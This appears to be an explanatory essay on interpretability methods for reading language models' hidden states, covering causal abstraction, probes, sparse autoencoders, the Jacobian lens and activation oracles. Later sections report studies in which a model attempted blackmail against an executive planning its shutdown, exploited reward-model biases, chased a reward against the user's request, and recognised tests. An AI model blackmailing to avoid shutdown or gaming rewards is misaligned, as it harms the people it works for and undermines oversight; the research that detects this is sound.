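L is the low-level system, here the network, and H is the high-level program. An intervention i fixes some of the network's values, and ω(i) is the corresponding intervention on the program. Run gives all the values after the computation, and τ translates the network's values into the program's. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω covers.

Take a network that adds three digits x, y and z with two hidden units:

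- p = (x + y) / 2
- q = 3z
- output = 2p + q / 3

The proposed program computes S = x + y, sets w = z, and returns S + w. The translation τ is S = 2p and w = q / 3, and leaves the output as it is. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). This gives p = 1.5, q = 9 and an output of 6, which translates to S = 3 and w = 3, as in the program.
2. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and note that p = 4.5.
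3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but set p to 4.5. The output is 9 + 3 = 12, and the translated values are S = 9 and w = 3.
4. Run the program on (1, 2, 3), but set S to 9, its value for (4, 5, 6). The program returns 12.

The two routes agree. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, or activation patching, because it replaces a value with the one the network computes for another input. The new value is therefore always one that really occurs in the network. Three digits allow 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so a computer can check every pair. If the two routes agree for every swap of p and of q, the program is a causal abstraction of the network.

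Experimenters can't test every pair of texts on a language model, so they test a sample and report the share of swaps after which the model and the program give the same output. This share is called interchange intervention accuracy. They also have to find the right part of the hidden state to swap. Because single numbers in that state rarely correspond to concepts, a method called distributed alignment search trains a rotation of the space so that swapping a few rotated coordinates makes the model's output match the program's.

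Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran this kind of search on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. For the layers in between, they tested programs that add two of the numbers and then the third. The program that starts with the first two numbers fitted best, but none fitted all the swaps, so there was no layer at which the model had cleanly finished one addition and not begun the other.

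A program that adds all three numbers in one step matched the model perfectly at every layer, because it specifies no intermediate steps that could be wrong. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we also know how much of the computation the program specifies. Pîslar and colleagues suggest using different programs for different inputs and reporting how many inputs a program with intermediate steps can explain at a given accuracy.

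### What compiler writers do

Compiler developers can try to prove that their compiler always translates correctly, or they can check each translation it produces. Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the second approach in 1998 and called it translation validation. A separate checker receives the source program and the compiled one and tries to prove that the compiled program does nothing the source doesn't allow. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so it would also suit a translator that is itself a trained network.

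The model's remaining layers determine exactly what output a hidden state leads to, so a checker could compare that behaviour with the translation's. Without a proof, the comparison covers only the inputs tested. A faithful translation also needs a definition of what the hidden state is about, which the remaining layers don't provide.

Decompilers, which turn machine code back into readable source code, show how much this last point matters. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) compared the original and recovered versions of thousands of functions on automatically generated inputs. One function, decode6, converts an index into coordinates on a grid whose last band is narrower than the others. A decompiler based on a language model recovered a version that passed all ten supplied tests, none of which reached the last band. For the input (100,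 16, 8), the original returns (12, 6) and the recovered version returns (8, −2). The two agreed on only 70 of 100 generated inputs. Across all the systems, 4.9 per cent of the recovered functions that passed every supplied test behaved differently from the originals on other inputs. For one system, 13 per cent did.

More readable output can be less faithful. Conventional decompilers leave placeholders such as "undefined4" where they can't resolve something, while language models tend to make something up. In one comparison, the best language model raised the share of functions that compiled from 75 to 90 per cent but lowered the share that behaved like the original from 74 to 62 per cent. A translator of hidden states could fail in the same way, which is another reason for its language to have an expression for "unknown".

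A decompiler works on a program that somebody wrote, so the original code can serve as a reference. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) found that 89 of 116 studies that used machine learning supported their claims by comparing the result with a reference, and far fewer ran the code. A trained language model has no original program, so researchers usually count matching outputs instead, as with the match accuracy of programs decompiled from transformers. Matching outputs alone don't show whether the program and the model reach them by the same steps.

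### Did the probe find the information or learn the task?

A probe that reads parts of speech from hidden states may succeed because the states encode them, or because the probe learned many words' tags during its own training. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a control task to distinguish these explanations. They worked with vectors from ELMo, an early language model, and 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them word by word.

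| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies. The probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer is nearly as accurate on nonsense tags, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3 per cent. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

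The argument assumes that random tags can't already be present in the hidden states. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because its probing method scored 74 per cent on random tags even though other tests had indicated that the method learned little by itself. The tags depend only on the word, and hidden states contain the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task ignores context. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorizes the tag for each word.

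A better control isolates the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will help when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

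Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. A probe for the partial sum in the adding network would pass any selectivity control, even though the network never uses that sum.

### Interventions that create a signal

Interventions were meant to close this gap, but Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found that they can mislead too. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". For each input, one of its components computes just two numbers, called its activation. The activation is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The first number has no effect on later layers. A positive second number would make them favour Paris, but it is always 0 for these prompts. Information about the city reaches the output by some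 other path.

Copying the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The output stays the same, which is the right result for a component that plays no part in producing it. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) does change the output. The two activations have the values 0.71 and −0.71 in this direction, which differ by 1.41, so the copy adds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1) to (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The second number is now active, and the model moves towards "Paris". An experimenter who searched for the most effective direction would conclude that the diagonal encodes the city, but the intervention has produced a signal that the model never produces by itself.

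The trick requires one direction that differs between the prompts but has no effect, and another that has an effect but is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues argue that MLP layers are likely to contain both, because the matrix that maps their results back to the residual stream discards many directions. They found examples in a task about who receives an object and in factual recall. They think the residual stream is less prone to the problem. In the first task, they also found a direction that passed further checks of its role.

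*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes their interpretation and defends the search method, partly by arguing that its results still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a fair answer if the goal is to steer the model, but reading the model's state requires the symbol to refer to something that was there before the intervention.

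In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a check that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. They compare the effect of copying along a learned direction with the effect of copying the whole state, which requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect. In the example above, copying along the other diagonal gives (0, −1), which pushes away from Paris and exactly cancels the first effect.

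Such excesses are common. On movie reviews, a direction learned by distributed alignment search shifted one small model's preference between "terrible" and "great" three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the method to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding larger effects. A large effect therefore does not prove that a translator has found the right part of the state.

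### Many explanations for one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Several programs compute XOR. One computes "A or B" and "not both" and combines them with "and". Another computes "A but not B" and "B but not A" and combines them with "or".

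Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched a small network and found 85 parts of it that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each part could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, all of them consistent with its activations. In a separate search, they looked for places in the network that behaved under intervention like the variables of two candidate programs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each program. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000.

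These are toy networks, and the paper leaves open whether language models have the same problem. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of valid explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. But the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the simplest explanation helps only a little, because many are equally simple or differ by a single unit.

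Whether this matters depends on the program that uses the translation. All valid explanations agree on the inputs and outputs, so a tool that only predicts outputs can use any of them. But their intermediate symbols differ. One translation may let a monitor check whether the network represents that at least one input is true, while another lacks that symbol, so the monitor has to check for "A but not B" instead. Two reports on the network's reasoning could then conflict even though the same evidence supports both.

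### Maps that do the computing

The most general result of this kind comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Causal abstraction by itself puts no limit on the map between hidden states and symbols. If any map is allowed, they prove, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
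- Different inputs lead to different hidden states in every layer.
- Every output can be reached from some hidden state in every layer.
- The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In the adding task, suppose a network gives each of the 1,000 inputs an arbitrary code number as its hidden state and looks up the answer at the end, without ever computing x + y. A map can still contain a table that assigns the partial sum 3 to the code for (1, 2, 3). When the experimenter changes this partial sum to 9, the map selects a state that leads to the output 12, such as the code for (4, 5, 3). Every intervention has the predicted effect because the map's table supplies the partial sums.

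Such maps are easy enough to learn in practice. Sutter and colleagues gave language models sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm determines the order of the names and then picks the recipient. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, it matched untrained models with random weights in 100 per cent of interventions. These models can't do the task, so the experiment succeeded even without the last of the five conditions.

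Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this problem in philosophy when they argued that an ordinary physical object runs any program under a loose enough mapping. In their reply to the new theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such a network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map does give control over the network, but they deny that this explains much. A useful explanation has to predict what happens in cases nobody has tried. For example, if a child can tell whether two shapes or two faces match because she has a general notion of sameness, she should also be able to tell whether two arrows match.

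One remedy is to limit the map, usually to rotations and other linear functions. With linear maps, the match to the name-order algorithm improved during training roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would hope. But this limit is justified only if the model encodes the variable linearly. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps could no longer find the comparisons in the third layer, but nonlinear maps could. Either the network encoded the comparisons nonlinearly or the nonlinear maps computed them themselves, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma.

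The other remedy is to test a translator on new words and new combinations. Holding back random sentences is too weak a test, because the perfect scores on untrained models came from sentences held back from training. The match broke down when the test sentences also contained names that were not in the map's training data. The translator's author should also run the same procedure on an untrained model and report the score.

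### When the two languages divide the world differently

All these tests require knowing which symbol should correspond to which state. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that there is always a fact about this. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The natural translation is "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits the same occasions, because wherever there is a rabbit there are rabbit parts. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai, but would first have to translate "same", and that translation can be adjusted to fit either reading. Quine concluded that incompatible translation manuals could fit everything the speakers would ever say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

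Gareth Evans objected in 1975 that combining words narrows the choice of translations. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, speakers should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with a white foot. A defender of Quine can reinterpret "white" as well, but this makes the translation manual more complicated. Evans's argument is another reason to test translators on combinations. Researchers also have an advantage over Quine's linguist because they can change any hidden state and watch the result. But Méloux and colleagues had the same access to their networks and still found thousands of rival interpretations.

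The more practical difficulty is that a model's concepts may not match the available symbols. Russian, for instance, has separate basic words for light and dark blue, while English has one. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein addressed such mismatches in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They trained pairs of networks to play cooperative games, such as telling a partner which of two colours or bird pictures is the target. The networks communicated in vectors, and there were no examples of these messages paired with English translations. So the researchers treated two messages as equivalent if they give a listener the same beliefs about what the speaker sees.

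Beliefs here are probabilities, so one can measure how far apart they are. The method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions p and q is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possibilities. It is 0 if they are identical. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Message | Light blue | Dark blue | Green | Divergence from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
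| "Blue" | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| "Green" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

"Blue" is clearly the better translation, but its divergence isn't zero, because the listener no longer knows that the colour is probably light. A translator could pass the divergence on along with the symbol, or use it to decide when the formal language needs a new symbol. Andreas and colleagues also proved that players who communicate through a translation that preserves beliefs lose only a limited amount of reward.

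Comparing beliefs is stricter than comparing actions. A driver who is going to brake anyway will brake after hearing either "a car is coming from the left" or "a car is coming from the right", but will believe different things. For hidden states, the corresponding test would be whether the same situations in the world are likely when the model is in a given state as when the expression is true. The result depends on the collection of texts used to estimate the probabilities. For example, "has a heart" and "has kidneys" would mean the same in any collection where every animal with one has the other.

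Belief matching doesn't refute Quine either, since "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" give a listener the same beliefs about every scene. How much this matters depends on what the programs do with the translation. Either translation works for a program that checks whether a rabbit is present, but a program that counts objects would report one under the first and dozens under the second.

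## Can the concepts in a model's hidden states be named?

To write chase(cats, dogs), a translator needs symbols for cats, dogs and chasing, and a way to match each symbol to a pattern in the hidden state. A probe can find such a pattern, but only if someone has already thought of the concept and collected examples of it. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that produce the vocabulary automatically. Some learn a list of features, others rank the words that a hidden state makes the model likely to produce, and the newest describe the hidden state in English sentences.

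### A learned list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a long list. The list usually contains many more vectors than a hidden state contains numbers. Each vector is a feature, and ideally it stands for a single concept. The first part of the network, the encoder, takes a hidden state h and calculates a strength for every feature:

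f = ReLU(Wh + b)

W and b are numbers learned in training. ReLU replaces negative results with 0, which leaves most features switched off. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each feature's vector d by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c:

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

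The first term is the squared distance between the hidden state and its reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using features, and the researchers choose its weight, λ. A higher λ gives shorter descriptions but worse reconstructions. The vectors d have a fixed length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

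Suppose the hidden state for the word "short" is (3, 4), and the list contains (1, 0) for words that begin with S, (0, 1) for small size, and (0.6, 0.8) for the word "short". The sum 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) rebuilds the state exactly, with a total strength of 7, and so does 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a total strength of 5. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the second.

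After training, each feature is identified only by a number. To name it, a person or a language model has to read the passages that activate it most and write a label. There can be millions of features, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* presents a pipeline in which language models write and score the labels. One way to score a label is to test whether a language model can use it to predict which other passages activate the feature. Such a label describes what activates the feature, which may differ from how the feature affects the model's output.

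### Can the list serve as a vocabulary?

The reconstructions are incomplete. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) trained lists of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and these accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) trained a list of 16 million features on GPT-4 and let the model continue from the rebuilt states. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. These models are now old, and researchers are still changing the method. For instance, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) include a version from June that uses averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

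A longer list divides concepts more finely. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained lists of different lengths on the same small model. A list of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A list of 4,096 features had three: one for the letters, one for the digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. A program that uses these features would need a different base64 rule for each list.

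Feature absorption is a worse problem for logic. Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. They found one that was active on most words beginning with S but inactive on "short", where a feature for that particular word carried the first-letter information instead. This happens because training favors one active feature over two, as in the example above. A logic program using negation as failure would treat the inactive feature as false and conclude that "short" doesn't begin with S, although the model has the information that it does.

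Two training runs also produce different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. The runs shared only 30 per cent of their features.

A sparse autoencoder may have no feature at all for some concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. One supposed bias was that recipes with chocolate score higher, so the model added chocolate to recipes. A sparse autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual habits such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

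A program can still use such a list as a fixed vocabulary for one layer of one model. If feature 1,544 reliably becomes active on base64, the program can raise an alarm whenever that feature is active. Problems arise when the program treats an inactive feature as evidence that the concept is absent, or when someone retrains the list and reuses the old rules.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

So far, a concept has been a direction that is more or less active, but some concepts have a shape. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle in two dimensions of their hidden states, and the months in another. If Monday is day 0, day n has the position

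(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7))

and each day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees. Three days after Saturday (day 5) would be day 8, which is the same point on the circle as day 1, or Tuesday. When the researchers moved the hidden state to another point on the circle, the models' answers to such questions changed as expected, so the circle plays a part in the calculation.

Seven symbols from monday to sunday would identify the point, but a program would also need to know their order. That order is easy to add for days but much harder to add for quantities with many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the length of a line of text to break it in the right place. The model represents the character count on a curve that twists through several dimensions. A sparse autoencoder covers this curve with overlapping features, each active for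 a range of lengths. A yes-or-no symbol for any of these features would turn a gradual change into a sudden one at an arbitrary threshold.

A formal language can include numbers as well as yes-or-no symbols, as in length(line2, 40). But the translator then has to convert a position on the curve into a number, so somebody must first have found the curve and worked out what quantity it represents.

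### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic found the J-space, the compact part of the embedding space that its models use for deliberate reasoning, with a method that takes its symbols from the model's own vocabulary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls this method the Jacobian lens. It gives each token in the vocabulary a vector at every layer, based on how a hidden state affects what the model may write later. It works like this:

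1. Run the model on a thousand texts similar to its training data.
2. For each token, calculate how a tiny change to its hidden state at a chosen layer would change the final hidden states at that token and all later ones. The result is a table of rates, the Jacobian. One entry might show, for example, that the fifth number of the final state rises by 0.2 for each unit added to the third number of the earlier state.
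3. Average these tables over all the tokens and texts. This gives one matrix J for the layer.
4. To read a new hidden state h, multiply it by J and apply the model's usual unembedding.
5. Sort the tokens by the resulting scores.

Averaging over many texts matters because a single text would mix up what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say with how the model uses that state in that text. The result is a ranked list of words that the hidden state disposes the model to say, even if none of them comes next.

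An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the hidden state, as if every layer used the same coordinates as the final layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article by an outside writer, compares it with the Jacobian lens on the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, close to the output. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was at the top from layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" at layer 25.

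The average can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* in October. It sorts hidden states into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It finds the unspoken steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

### Swapping one word for another

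To find out whether the model uses these words, the Anthropic researchers exchanged them inside the hidden state. They split the state into an amount a of the "spider" vector, an amount b of the "ant" vector and a remainder r, and swapped the two amounts:

a·spider + b·ant + r → b·spider + a·ant + r

Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap, it wrote "6". In another test, the researchers replaced France with China in questions about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap gave the correct answer for China each time, which is how a symbol shared by different rules in a program would behave.

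Across 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, swaps produced the expected answer in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. A broader test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four different questions for each. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength. The doubled swaps are weaker evidence, because they can push the hidden state to values that the model wouldn't produce by itself. Most failures occurred where the original word was weak in the hidden state before the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words.

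The "spider" vector might already have contained some "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers at different depths. Swaps of intermediate steps took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the stack of layers than swaps of answers, so the model had used "spider" before it arrived at "8".

In a further test, the researchers obtained vectors for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. They split each vector into a part that a few lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part carried only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the relevant lens words at their original values. These results are evidence against the worry that any sufficiently strong change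 would have worked.

But the words don't control everything the model does. In one experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced Spanish with French in the hidden states. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers could read "Spanish" with the lens in both cases, so the concept was real, but only the first task depended on it. A rule such as write(L) ← language(passage, L) would wrongly predict that the model would continue in French.

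### Suppressing the words

The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. The strongest version of this intervention reduced accuracy on questions with an unspoken step almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on translation, summaries and trivia questions without answer options fell below that of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

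Removing selected words from a model's hidden states can reveal tendencies that its answers alone would not. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had the opportunity to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. Suppressing these and related words reduced the share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test from 71 to 3 per cent, and increased blackmail attempts from none to 13 in 180 runs.

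### How much of the hidden state the lens covers

Anthropic's J-space consists of the states that a small number of lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can combine to form. Without this limit, it would include almost every state, because there are more lens vectors than dimensions. About 25 are typically active at once in the middle layers. They explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in the hidden states, beyond what the same number of random vectors would explain. The rest includes a good deal of grammar and bookkeeping. *J-Space* points out that the 10 per cent is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions or the information.

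So the lens reconstructs hidden states poorly but works quite well for intervention. A program could use it to identify which concept the model is reasoning with, but not to rebuild the whole hidden state.

The readout has gaps even as a word list. Each lens vector belongs to a single token, so a concept without a one-token name appears in fragments or not at all. "Prompt injection", an instruction hidden in a text to hijack the model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The researchers have tried deriving vectors for longer phrases but think this needs more work. The lens is also imprecise about quantities. For a line of 40 characters, it showed "forty" but also 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". In roughly the first third of the layers, it shows mostly noise.

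The readout can also include words that aren't in the text. After reading just "shark", the model had "whale", "submarine" and "ocean" in its J-space. With longer lists of animals, the readout soon contained nearly all the animals on the list, including those the model hadn't read yet. With lists of unrelated words, it contained only about six of the words already read at any point. The model seems to represent a category by activating its members. A translator that turned each word in the readout into a fact, such as mentioned(whale), would therefore produce many false statements.

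The readout is also unordered, so the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show what has eight of what. The researchers think the model may have more structure that the lens can't detect, and recovering how concepts combine takes other methods.

### Could single neurons provide the symbols?

The lens has also revived the older idea of using the network's own neurons as the vocabulary. A neuron in an MLP computes one number and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many respond to unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what neurons add to the stream. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning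 across most layers.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single neurons mix several concepts. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, a translator wouldn't need a sparse autoencoder, and so would avoid the problem that different training runs produce different lists of concepts.

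But a neuron's output may correspond to a word rather than a thing. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the text is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. A logic program that used this neuron as the symbol john would attribute the Gospel and the tool to the same individual. Making a model get a fact wrong also usually takes changes to many neurons, so no single neuron can stand for the fact.

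### Asking questions about a hidden state

Describing hidden states in sentences avoids both the fixed list and the single-token limit. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models ("oracles") to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model had learned to play Taboo, where it must get the user to guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word, "tree".

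The training needs hidden states for which the right answer is already known. *LatentQA*, the forerunner of this work, generated the questions and answers automatically. For instance, a model is told to give a paradox that involves quantum mechanics. The researchers take hidden states from the conversation and train the oracle to answer a question about how the assistant is behaving. The right answer follows from the instruction. The standard training for an Activation Oracle adds yes-or-no classification tasks and predicting the words before or after the hidden states it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that each added kind of training data improved the results.

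A correct answer is hard to interpret, because the oracle may have reconstructed the surrounding text from the hidden state and worked out the answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason the oracles are hard to evaluate. The Taboo test has less of this problem than most tests because the model never writes the secret word, although the model's hints do point to it. The 2026 paper uses better training conversations and gives the oracle hidden states from several layers and tokens. According to the paper, though, the largest gains will probably come from replacing the prediction of nearby words with a better training task.

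The question can also distort an oracle's answer, and a program could easily store the resulting error as a fact. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles with a simple recipe and found that rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 percentage points. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle output a confident explanation that the user had chosen the name "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable, which had nothing to do with the case.

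### Describing a hidden state without a question

Natural Language Autoencoders, the paired models of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, describe hidden states without being asked a question. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, writes the descriptions, and another, the reconstructor, rebuilds the hidden states from them. Training has two stages. In the first, Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes many pieces of text. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the hidden state at the end of the text, and the reconstructor learns to produce that hidden state from the summary. After this stage, the rebuilt states account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the original states.

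In the second stage, the verbalizer describes new hidden states and receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original hidden state. The reconstructor learns from these descriptions at the same time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. Nothing rewards a description for being true. Anthropic explains that nobody knows what a hidden state encodes, so the researchers can't check the descriptions directly and use the reconstruction instead.

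The two copies might therefore develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the text did turn into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. When the researchers paraphrased the finished system's descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

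A description's meaning can still be partly false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real collection of such records that the text didn't mention. Removing false but related statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones, so false statements that are close to the truth may help the reconstructor. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements are right more often when they describe the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. The researchers found these patterns in statements about the input text, which they could check. Statements about what the model is planning or suspecting can't be checked that way.

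The researchers edited some descriptions to see whether the model's output would change. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit and related words in the description with a mouse and words to match, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and added the difference to the model's hidden state. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house". In a second experiment, the model had been told that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave them despite the user asking for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description must have captured something about the reward that influenced the choice.

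### What text and formal languages each offer

Text can express ideas that no one listed in advance. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Text descriptions of its hidden states suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, even before the text contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. A sparse autoencoder or the Jacobian lens might have shown "Russian", but not that the model was treating it as the user's native language. A formal language could express this as native_language(user, russian), but only if its designer had included that relation.

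A formal language gives each expression one meaning and lets a program detect contradictions. The descriptions contain contradictions, and when the researchers rewrote them to remove the contradictions, the reconstructions became clearly worse. Part of the loss may come from other information that the rewrite cut, but the contradictions may also convey the model's uncertainty. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so a translator would have to express the conflict as alternatives with probabilities. The verbalizer also samples its words at random, so two descriptions of the same state can differ, and a program can't tell from the wording alone whether they mean the same thing.

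Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to count how often a model suspected that it was being tested. They obtained descriptions of the model's hidden states at 50 tokens of each response and had another language model, the grader, decide whether any of them expressed this suspicion. This produces a formal statement that is true or false for each transcript. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions, but it flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The researchers warn that a rate of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested. The rate therefore couldn't be used directly as a probability in a ProbLog program.

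### Two laboratories change their priorities

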